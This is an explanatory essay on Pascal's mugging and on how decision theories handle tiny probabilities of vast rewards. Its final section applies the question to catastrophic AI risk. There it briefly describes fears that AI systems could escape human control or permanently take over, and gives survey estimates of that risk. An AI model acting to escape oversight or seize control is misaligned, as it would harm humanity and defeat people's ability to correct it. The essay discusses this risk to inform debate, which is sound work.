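de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If its utilities are unbounded in both directions, no policy has a defined expected utility. De Blanc calls one assumption of this version philosophically questionable, which is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. It is like assuming that a person cares about her perception of her family and not about her family.

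The theorem shows only that unbounded utilities can't be combined with its other conditions. According to LessWrong, people sometimes misread it as showing that nobody can consistently have unbounded utilities. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the conflict, including an uncomputable utility function and a smaller set of hypotheses, and suggests that bounded utility may be the simplest. Anyone who keeps a computable, unbounded utility function and changes only the probabilities must break one of the first two conditions, either by giving some computable hypotheses zero probability or by letting the probabilities shrink faster than any program can track.

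### One probability for any promise

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) returns to the question that leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in Bostrom's story. The mugger asks Pascal for a single probability that the mugger will keep *any* promise he might make. Like a catch-all hypothesis, the question covers cases that Pascal has not thought of when he answers.

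Unlike the rare illnesses in the doctor's "something else", which had to share its probability, the promises do not have to share Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶. Someone who would keep every possible promise would keep each particular one, so promises of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁰⁰ days each get at least the full 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal's only protection is that hearing the promise gives him new information, which may make him trust the mugger less, as the mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue admits.

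Their Pascal tries four answers and decides that none of them works.

Pascal can set **a fixed minimum** above zero for the probability that the promise will be kept, however large the promised reward. The mugger then promises a reward large enough to outweigh the low probability. Pascal complains that this is like a contest to name the higher number, which the person who goes second always wins.

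Pascal can make his probability fall as fast as the reward rises by giving a promise of x happy days a probability of 1 ÷ [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)] of being kept. No single promise is then worth even a millionth of a day. He doesn't know which promise is coming, so he guesses that the probability of its being x days is 1/2ˣ, which makes the whole offer worth a few billionths of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who says that whenever the mugger promises x days, 2ˣ other people silently promise the same. Multiplying by 2ˣ cancels the 1/2ˣ, so each x now contributes x ÷ [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)], which approaches one millionth as x grows. Infinitely many contributions of about a millionth add up to an infinite total. Pascal thinks the Boss's story has a probability of only one in 1,000 quadrillion, but multiplying an infinite total by that probability leaves it infinite.

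Pascal can make the probability fall much faster by replacing x with 2ˣ in the denominator, which makes the total finite and tiny even with all the Boss's friends. The mugger objects that this is ad hoc, because Pascal was satisfied with the first formula until it gave an answer he disliked. The mugger adds that Pascal will have to change the formula again when he hears about someone more powerful than the Boss.

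Pascal can refuse to give probabilities. The mugger then asks what other claims he would treat this way, and Pascal has no principle that would limit the refusal to muggers.

The first two failures are decisive, but the third is less clear. Pascal had not considered the possibility of the Boss, and people may reasonably revise their probabilities when they become aware of new possibilities. The shopkeeper did not cheat by thinking of the faulty till. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that even Bostrom's Pascal initially rates a return of 20,000 livres as much less probable than one of 100, and that the mugger does not object. A larger promise is harder to keep and more tempting to invent, so there is an independent reason to give it a lower probability.

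It is much harder to find an independent reason for the probability to fall fast enough as the promised reward grows. If a promise of x days has a probability of about 1/2ˣ, then a promise of 3↑↑↑3 days is far less probable than it would be under Solomonoff induction, which favors hypotheses with short descriptions. So Pascal has to reject the complexity prior, at least for rewards, and he needs a better reason than wanting to keep his wallet.

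Refusing to answer is also easier to defend than Hiller and Hasan's Pascal thinks, since some philosophers hold that a catch-all hypothesis has no definite prior probability. But refusing only postpones the problem, because once the mugger has named a reward, Pascal must either hand over the wallet or keep it.

### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson proposed lowering the prior probability of "I can affect N people" in proportion to N, an adjustment now known as a leverage penalty. His reason was that only a very small share of people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others. If one person in a population of N controls what happens to the rest, someone picked at random has a 1 in N chance of being that person. Multiplying a reward of N lives by a probability of about 1/N gives an expected value of about one life, however large N is.

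This is the only repair that starts from a fact about the situation the mugger describes. It follows from counting people and would hold even if nobody had ever worried about Pascal's mugging.

*Pascal's Muggle* raises a serious objection to answering the mugger with a tiny prior. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, and the listener replies that the prior probability is one in a googolplex. The mugger then opens a fiery hole in the sky, which the neighbours see too. The listener still refuses, because overcoming that prior would take about a googol bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that even a century of sensory experience could not favour a hypothesis by more than 10^(10²⁶) to 1, which is far too little. The title compares the listener to the Muggles of the Harry Potter books, who cannot see the magic around them.

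The objection applies to ordinary science too. In the same story, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. They imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people, so everyone alive today would have some influence on a googolplex lives. Her colleague has to reject the equations, however well they fit the telescope data.

For smaller numbers the penalty is manageable. Yudkowsky applies it to humanity's apparent position at the start of a very long future:

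1. The galaxies we can reach might support very roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life.
2. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, for up to a century or so each, and together they may decide whether that future happens.
3. Allowing for about ten decisions of similar importance in the whole history, the prior for being one of these early humans is 10¹¹ × 10 ÷ 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸.

Overcoming this prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, since 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸. Our eyes send the brain roughly a megabit every second. Yudkowsky thinks looking around a room on Earth provides enough evidence, because almost nobody else in the history of the universe would have the same experience.

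However, a megabit of data need not provide a megabit of evidence. To count as 226 bits of evidence, the experience has to be 10⁶⁸ times as probable for an early human as for anyone else. If even one in 10²⁰ of the future centuries of life were a faithful simulation of early life on Earth, there would be 10⁶⁰ simulated centuries like ours and only 10¹¹ real ones. The experience therefore provides enough evidence only if such simulations are extremely rare. Yudkowsky acknowledges that simulations would dilute our influence, but says the penalty itself gives no reason to believe in them.

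Yudkowsky also found that the penalty lets a person respond to evidence without believing the mugger. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times as probable if he is honest as it is if he is lying. The listener raises the probability from 1/N to a billion/N, and multiplying by N lives gives an expected value of a billion lives. She should pay him while remaining almost certain that he is lying. The offer's expected value depends on the strength of the evidence and not on N, which is attractive, but Yudkowsky called the reasoning suspicious and "overly clever". If the sky opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and start again.

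*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* is harsher and calls the penalty "a crude hack" that changes the probabilities because the utilities are fixed. Its author would pay the mugger after the miracle, for the more ordinary reason that anyone who can tear open the sky has easier ways to get five dollars and so has little to gain by lying.

The leverage penalty alone leaves two more problems. If every possible N contributes about one life, the sum over infinitely many values of N is still infinite. Saving one life on average for five dollars would also be a bargain. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, which gives more complex stories less weight. The weights then have a finite total, and so does the sum.

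The other gap is that Hanson's argument counts other people, but Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, so nobody has to be special among 10¹⁸ people. A defender could count days instead, and say that very few days in such a long life could decide all the others. That extension is reasonable, but it shows that the penalty depends on what we choose to count. If the mugger offered a collector 10¹⁸ stamps, for example, we would have to treat each stamp as though it might have been the one making the decision.

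### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan leave the small probability unchanged and instead consider what might happen if Pascal refuses. In their dialogue, a stranger points out that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he kept his wallet. This is absurd, as is the original offer. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to remote rewards for paying but not to equally remote rewards for refusing. If each reward for paying can be paired with a reward for refusing of the same size and probability, the two cancel and Pascal can ignore both.

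This is the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager, adapted to finite stakes. It keeps expected value theory and doesn't require Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. Hiller and Hasan give cases where the symmetry fails. If Pascal fears that the mugger is about to knock him out, he can divide the period of danger into quadrillionths of a second, each with a tiny probability of the blow. Those probabilities still count, because stepping back reduces every one of them and nothing offsets the reduction. They say the symmetry also fails for driving a car, because driving is slightly more likely to make the climate worse than better.

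So the symmetry holds only if we know of nothing that connects the action with one outcome more than with its opposite. The mugger's promise might seem to be such a connection, because people do what they promise more often than they do the exact reverse. Yudkowsky argues that the possibilities would have to balance to an absurd number of decimal places. Suppose refusing gives Pascal a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, and paying raises that chance by 2%. Paying then adds 2 expected happy days, which are worth more than the wallet. If the reward is 10²⁰ days, an increase of 0.02% is enough.

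Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's request may count against him. A being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's 10 livres, so asking for them is more typical of people without powers. This is plausible, and the reply to *Pascal's Muggle* makes a similar point about the five dollars. But the remote possibility of a reward would still determine Pascal's decision, now in favor of refusing, instead of balancing out. If paying makes the reward 2% less probable, then for a large enough reward Pascal should give up everything he owns to avoid paying.

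Approximately matched pairs don't solve the convergence problem either. If the sum of the rewards on each side doesn't converge, and each pair differs by 1%, the sum of the differences need not converge, so the pairs have to match exactly. Hiller and Hasan can say that Pascal has no reason to favour either side, so he should treat them as equal. That is a principle about how to assign probabilities in ignorance, and it is most convincing when the mugger has offered no evidence.

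*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a 2021 sequel by Balfour, tries to break the symmetry with more realistic claims. The mugger appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and to the tiny chance that an everyday action, such as buying someone a pint, affects it. Hiller and Hasan accept that their reply works here only if the opposite effects are equally likely, and they think at least some are.

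### Shrinking a rough estimate

The third repair treats the mugger's offer as a very bad measurement. Holden Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written for GiveWell, starts with the example of BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at its average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The three perfect reviews count for less because they could easily be luck.

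Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to estimates of how much good an action does. Suppose experience suggests that the values of a person's possible actions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates that one action has a value of X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also X. The true value could therefore easily be 0 or 2X. Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, in which each weight is one divided by the variance (the standard deviation squared). The weights are 1 for the prior and 1/X² for the estimate:

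(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X ÷ (1 + X²)

The table compares this with a cruder correction, in which a person judges the estimate 99.99% likely to be worthless and so multiplies it by 0.0001.

| Estimate X | Multiplied by 0.0001 | Bayesian adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The mugger can win against the crude correction by naming a larger number, but under the Bayesian correction a larger number makes his offer worth less. Karnofsky finds this intuitive, because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm 100, which is more believable than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3.

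The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the error grows with the claim. If the estimate is 1,000 but its error is instead only 1, the weights are equal and the adjusted value is 500. This seems right for a well-tested estimate, and it means that good evidence can still support a large claim.

The other assumption is that the prior has thin tails, meaning that the probabilities of extreme values fall very quickly. A normal prior gives a value of at least 10 a probability of about 10⁻²³, and a value of at least 1,000 a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. The prior therefore effectively rules out the mugger's claim before he makes it.

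Suppose instead that the prior reserves a one in a million chance that the value is X, and otherwise stays as it was. Because the estimate is so rough, it is only about 1.6 times as likely to come out at X when the true value is X as when the true value is near 0. The chance that the value is X therefore rises to only about 1.6 in a million. But if X is a billion, the adjusted value is about 1,600, compared with one billionth under the original prior.

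The prior's tails can be somewhat fatter than those of a normal distribution. With an error this large, any prior with a mean of 0 and a finite variance gives an adjusted value of roughly the variance divided by X, once X is large enough. But a finite variance requires the probability of a value above X to fall faster than 1/X². A complexity prior does not meet that condition, because 3↑↑↑3 takes so few bits to describe. Karnofsky's formula therefore assumes that the probability of a reward shrinks fast enough as the reward grows, which is the assumption that Yudkowsky's case calls into question.

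Toby Ord made a related objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that people should pull rough estimates towards their prior, but said that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed) was right for the mugger's case. Karnofsky's prior comes from life experience, which is a good guide to ordinary charities but contains almost no information about the probability of astronomical effects.

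In 2014 Karnofsky published another GiveWell version, with much fatter tails. It compares medians instead of means because the fat tails produced unrealistically high means. An action is equally likely to do better or worse than its median, so a small chance of a vast reward hardly affects the median. But a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people hardly affects it either, if the action otherwise does nothing. Using medians to choose between actions would therefore mean giving up expected value, which is a much larger step than correcting an estimate.

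### Mistakes about the probability itself

Karnofsky's adjustment allows for errors in the estimated value of an action. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, asks whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for errors in his probabilities. After losing his wallet, Pascal plans for the next mugger, who will be one of two equally common kinds. One kind is honest with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and the other with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but Pascal can only guess at random which kind he has met. So whatever he guesses, the true probability that the mugger is honest averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

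Suppose Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and each mugger offers a deal that seems to him to be worth 1.5. If he guesses that the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of delivering, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. That promise is really worth 0.75 days, so he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are really worth about 7,500. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest.

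Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and stay with 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. That would remove the odd pattern, but a mugger who knew the figure could set his promise to match it. In real life, Pascal's impressions would also carry some information, so he would have to decide how far to trust them and could get that wrong too.

Russell then considers errors spread evenly across orders of magnitude, so that Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. Such errors tend to exaggerate expected values. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁶ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle figure. This is a good reason for donors to discount speculative projects with enormous estimated benefits, and it can also justify refusing a mugger whose offer looks only moderately generous. But the discount is always finite, so if Pascal divides every offer by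 a million, the mugger can promise a million times as many days.

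## Can very small probabilities simply be ignored?

One defence against the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero when making a decision. The promised reward then has no effect on the decision, however large it is. The credence itself doesn't change, so later evidence can still raise it above the threshold.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in a 1714 letter, as a solution to the St Petersburg game. In this game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. If the prize starts at $2, each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet few people would pay even $50 to play.

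*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes three proposed thresholds. The last column of the table gives the game's value to someone who ignores every length with a probability below the threshold.

| Proposer | Threshold | Comparable chance | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 18th century | 1 in 10,000 | A man of 56 dies within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet, 18th century | 1 in 144,768 | The rise in a man's daily chance of dying between 37 and 47 | $17 |
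| Monton, 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A fair coin lands tails about 51 times in a row | $50 |

Buffon and Condorcet both based their arguments on the small probabilities that reasonable people already ignore. The philosopher Bradley Monton instead considered what would happen to someone who ignored none. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes his example, in which the prizes are days of life and the game stops after 999 tosses. The game's expected value is 999 days, so a person with 1,000 days left to live who ignores no small probabilities should be willing to stake almost all of them. She would then have a 7 in 8 chance of dying within ten days.

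Monton concludes that we should ignore very small probabilities. In 2014 Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, had argued only that we may ignore them, because no practical decision requires infinite precision. With Monton's threshold, either view would let Bostrom's Pascal ignore the mugger's offer, however many days it included, because he thought the mugger had a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise.

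### The same risk under two descriptions

Suppose a government ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000. Its advisers estimate that an epidemic killing ten million people has a probability of 3 in 100,000 next year. That is above the threshold, so the government counts 300 expected deaths and pays for precautions. Then an official divides the estimate among ten viruses that could cause such an epidemic, giving each a probability of 3 in 1,000,000. Every entry is now below the threshold, so the government counts no expected deaths, even though it has no new evidence about the risk.

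The threshold makes the decision depend on how the possibilities are divided. Without it, listing the ten possibilities separately would have made no difference, because ten probabilities of 3 in 1,000,000 still add up to 3 in 100,000.

Barrington shows that the problem can arise even when everyone describes their own situation correctly. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore outcomes with probabilities below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians inside and the other with 101, and each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit. Boris has to take the risk to civilians into account, but Doris can ignore both of her outcomes and fire.

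A person who ignores all risks below some threshold also ignores the differences between them. Barrington points out that this person will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller risk of the same disaster, and between equally small risks of a bad outcome and a far worse one.

Kosonen gives another example of how grouping matters, in which a donor has $10,000 to give. On Kosonen's figures, an AI catastrophe has a probability of about 0.1% this century, and the donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing it. With Condorcet's threshold, the donor can't ignore the catastrophe if she groups possibilities by what happens, but she can ignore everything the donation might achieve if she groups them by whether her money makes the difference.

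### Attempts to fix the description

Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as the same unless the person prefers one to the other. This merges the ten epidemics, as long as each would kill the same number of people. It doesn't help Doris, who prefers 99 deaths to 101. It can also lead to very large risks being ignored. Suppose an accident has a probability of one half and could kill any number of people from 1 to 60,000, with each number equally likely. Every death toll then has a probability of 1 in 120,000, so the government would ignore the accident. Grouping the death tolls into bands would prevent this, but which risks the government ignored would then depend on how wide the bands were.

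Ignoring improbable outcomes can also lead someone to choose an option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. In an example based on Kosonen's, a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold for ignoring an outcome is 3%.

| Number drawn | Ticket A pays | Ticket B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52 to 100 | $0 | $0 |

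The $100 prize has a probability of 1% with A and 2% with B, so the buyer ignores it in both cases and rescales the other probabilities. Ticket A is then worth 0.50 ÷ 0.99 × $10, or $5.05, while B is worth 0.49 ÷ 0.98 × $10, or $5.00. She chooses A, although B never pays less and pays $90 more if the number is 50.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) describes a more defensible version, called tail discounting, without endorsing it. A person orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and cuts off a slice at each end whose probability equals the threshold. She uses the slices only to break ties. The ten epidemics all lie at the bad end, with a combined probability of 3 in 100,000. Cutting off 1 in 100,000 leaves 2 in 100,000, or about 200 expected deaths, however many viruses are on the list. Boris and Doris are each left with a 0.1%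 chance of killing about 100 people, and ticket B beats ticket A on the tie-break.

The remaining problem is that whether an outcome gets cut off depends on everything else that might happen. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a woman has a 98% chance of winning $1. In the other 2% of cases, she can either take nothing or accept a coin toss that wins her $1 or loses her $1 million. If she chooses in advance, the loss has only a 1% chance, so she ignores it and prefers the toss. If she waits until she knows that she is in the 2%, the loss has a 50% chance, so she turns the toss down. Kosonen shows that she would therefore pay a small fee in advance to commit to the toss, however large the possible loss.

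She could avoid the fee by sticking to a plan. But Kosonen objects that she would then have to go through with a toss that has a 50% chance of costing her $1 million, when she could decline it and lose nothing. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure like tail discounting either still favours some tiny chances of enormous prizes or produces circular preferences. The paper also argues that varying the threshold with the context doesn't help.

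### Risks that people ignore one at a time

Small probabilities also accumulate. Suppose a shortcut across a railway line saves a minute and carries a 1 in 200,000 chance of death. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 will ignore that risk every time she crosses. If she crosses twice a day for 50 years, she makes 36,500 crossings and has about a 17% chance of being killed.

Monton and Nicholas Smith reply that people should judge relevantly similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, similarly treats wearing a seatbelt as a way to reduce an overall risk. Most people would justify a seatbelt this way, but the answer again depends on how choices are grouped. A tourist who uses the shortcut once could ignore the danger, while a resident could not, even though each crossing saves either of them a minute at the same risk. An ordinary expected value calculation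 doesn't depend on grouping. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 in 200,000 chance of death shortens life by about 105 minutes on average, so the shortcut is not worth taking even once.

The risks may also be spread over many people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has a tiny chance of success, but if they all fire, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignores her own chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve as a group, but then whether one of them should fire depends on how many strangers have similar systems.

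In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith proposes a different test for which risks to ignore. On his normic theory of risk, a risk is small if the event would be very abnormal and call for a special explanation. A lottery win is improbable but needs no special explanation, since some ticket has to win. Abnormality doesn't add up as probability does. The risk that any of ten viruses will cause an epidemic is only as large as the largest of the ten individual risks, so assessing the viruses separately or together gives the same result.

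The drawback is that 36,500 railway crossings may then be no riskier than one. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson raised this objection in 2024, arguing that risks do add up. Martin Smith replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026) that reinterpreting the theory, especially its idea of maximal risk, avoids their criticisms to some extent. Any version of the theory still has to explain why a 17% chance of death is a good reason to build a footbridge.

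### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty also arises without thresholds. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and continues in the same way.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
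|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks good, because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. Yet someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any reward that is certain.
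2. Suppose a large enough increase in the reward can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then there is always another trade that makes the ticket better.
3. Enough slight falls will bring the probability below any level above zero.
4. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first.

There are only three ways to respond, whatever numbers the devil uses:

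- **Recklessness** accepts the conclusion. For any certain reward and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger reward at that probability is better.
- **Timidity** rejects step 2. At some point, no increase in the reward can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Intransitivity** rejects step 4. Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

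Someone with intransitive preferences might take every trade and then pay to exchange the last ticket for the first, leaving her where she started but with less money. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this option and focus on the other two.

Using a threshold is a form of timidity, but the refusal comes very late in the sequence of trades. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the dying person accepts 9,205 trades and refuses the next one. By then she has swapped a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that is 99.99% likely to be worthless. Kosonen notes that a vague threshold might make this problem a little less severe.

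Timidity is hard to defend even when the probabilities are not tiny. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 people if it does. An engineer can make it save 10,000 people, but in 1 of every 100 cases where it would have worked, it will save only 999. The change seems clearly worthwhile. She can then raise 10,000 to 100,000 and lower 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If no number of lives can make up for a fall from 10% to 9.9%, at least one of those changes must have been a mistake.

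### A ceiling on value

The most natural explanation for timidity is that value has an upper limit. For someone who maximises expected value, the two amount to the same thing. Suppose the value of n extra happy lives is:

10⁹ × n ÷ (n + 10⁹)

One life is then worth almost exactly 1, a billion lives are worth 500 million, and no number of lives is worth as much as a billion. An offer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is therefore always worth less than 10⁻⁷, so the mugger fails. The ceiling doesn't depend on how anyone groups outcomes, and it also solves the convergence problem that de Blanc identified. Kosonen calls bounded utility the orthodox view in decision theory, although Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, mention several writers who defend unbounded utility.

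The cost appears when a great deal is already at stake. Suppose a headache is a millionth as bad as one life is good, and compare two bets on the same coin:

- Heads creates 10²⁵ happy lives and tails gives one person a headache.
- Heads creates 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives and tails gives two people headaches.

The first 10²⁵ lives bring the total value so close to the ceiling that the rest add less than 10⁻⁷, while the extra headache subtracts 10⁻⁶. The first bet therefore has the higher expected value. Kosonen calls this kind of result ethically untenable. A limit on how bad things can be has a similar effect, since one extra lollipop could then outweigh a vast number of additional unhappy lives.

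Beckstead and Thomas add that how close the world is to a ceiling on value depends on what has already happened elsewhere. If 10²⁵ people had led happy lives in remote galaxies long ago, then under such a ceiling, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would now have almost no value. They find a ceiling more plausible for extra years of one person's life, though they are sceptical of that too.

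### Uncertainty about everything else

In *Exceeding expectations*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney explores a rule that sets no probability threshold and no ceiling on value. It permits any option that no other option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

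This settles very little if only the payoffs of the choice itself are counted. A certain gain of 1 is more likely to reach 1 than a 1% chance of 1,000 is, but the gamble is more likely to reach 1,000, so neither dominates. The total value of the world, however, also includes many things that the choice doesn't affect, and nobody knows how much they add up to. Suppose this background value differs from its middle estimate by 200 on average, and that larger differences are exponentially less probable. The table shows the chance that the total, measured from the middle estimate, reaches various levels.

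| Total is at least | With the certain gain | With the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 95.92% | 95.94% |
| 0 | 50.25% | 50.50% |
| 500 | 4.12% | 5.02% |

The gamble now does better at every level, so the person must take it. But if its chance of success is only 0.1%, no prize is large enough. Even an infinite prize would raise the chance of reaching zero only to 50.05%, which is less than the certain gain gives her. Neither option then dominates, and she may choose either. In this example the dividing line is a chance of about 1 in 200, which is the certain gain divided by the average uncertainty in the background.

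The rule produces something like a threshold without anyone choosing a number, and it never recommends a ticket like A over one like B. Its weakness is that the threshold depends on background uncertainty. Someone who cares about all happy days equally, and whose estimate of the world's total is uncertain by 10¹⁷ days, would have a threshold of about 10⁻¹⁷. She would then have to give up one day for a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of 10¹⁸ days, which is the offer Bostrom's mugger made.

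### Fanaticism

In 2022 the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson used background uncertainty to defend fanaticism, the view that any tiny probability of a large enough good outweighs a modest good that is certain. (This is nearly the same as recklessness.) For any long shot with a large enough prize, there is some possible background so uncertain that the long shot dominates the certain gain. It seems wrong for the better choice to depend on distant events that the choice can't affect, so if the long shot is better with that background, it should also be better without it.

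An opponent of fanaticism could reply that the background does matter. Wilkinson answers with a case in which the uncertain background is the history of ancient Egypt, and the opponent prefers the long shot because it dominates. She also knows that she would prefer the certain gain if she learned exactly how much good that history contained, whatever the amount. So she is rejecting the option she knows she would choose if she were better informed.

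The argument is strong, but Jeffrey Russell found that fanatics have the same problem. Kosonen presents the case with two versions of the St Petersburg game in which the prizes are happy lives. The ordinary game gives 2ⁿ lives if the coin is tossed n times, and the improved one gives 2ⁿ + 1. The improved game dominates the ordinary one, so it should be better. But a fanatic values a chance to play either game above any finite number of lives. Once she learns that she has won 1,025 lives in the improved game, or any other number, she would rather exchange them for a fresh play of the ordinary game. So she too prefers the improved game while knowing that she would change her mind whatever its outcome.

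This can cost her money. Suppose she holds the improved game and will be able to pay $100 to swap its result for the ordinary game. She knows she will accept, so she pays $50 now to have the offer withdrawn. She could have kept the improved game for free by refusing the offer. Russell also showed that two principles used to support fanaticism, stochastic dominance and the general principle that unaffected things don't matter, are inconsistent with each other. Kosonen finds the debate inconclusive.

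Fanaticism has other problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite certainty, which brings back Pascal's wager. Hájek and Jackson point out that the wager doesn't need an infinite reward. Only finitely many people will ever consider it, so one of them has the smallest positive credence in God, and a large enough finite reward would persuade even that person. Also, if someone handles her uncertainty about moral theories by maximising expected value, any credence in a reckless theory will make her act recklessly.

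Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends the common-sense view that some long shots are not worth taking. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that satisfying the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality requires giving up very plausible principles. Tarsney prefers an intermediate position that allows a person not to rank some long shots against sure gains. She could then refuse the mugger without having to refuse every similar offer.

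The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He responds to the devil's trades by arguing that people can set formal decision theory aside when the values are huge, since they did without it for almost all of history. That is a reasonable answer to an offer of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but it doesn't help the government decide about an epidemic with a probability of 3 in 100,000, because public health officials already have to plan for death tolls of ten million.

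## Is catastrophic AI risk a small-probability claim that can be dismissed?

Some AI researchers warn that AI could kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control of its future. A common fear is that developers will build systems far more capable than people and then fail to control them. Another is that people will use AI to design weapons such as new viruses. Critics sometimes call these concerns "Pascalian" and suggest that acting on them would be like handing a wallet to Pascal's mugger.

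A critic who dismisses catastrophic AI risk as a small-probability claim may mean that the catastrophe is extremely unlikely, that any one person's effect on it is tiny, or that the probabilities have no trustworthy basis. These objections need different answers. Suppose experts put the risk at 5%. That is 500 times the 1 in 10,000 threshold below which Buffon would ignore a risk, so the first objection fails. The other two could still hold, because a donor might have almost no effect on the risk and the 5% might be a guess.

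### How likely do researchers and forecasters think it is?

Many of the figures people quote come from two older studies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

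The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer figures from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Forecasters gave one answer for a world of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world of rapid progress, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then. The table gives the experts' median answers.

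| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the lowest figure, 0.08%, is 1 in 1,250. Since 10% of humanity is about 800 million people, that probability implies at least 640,000 expected deaths. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would raise the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before one this large could happen.

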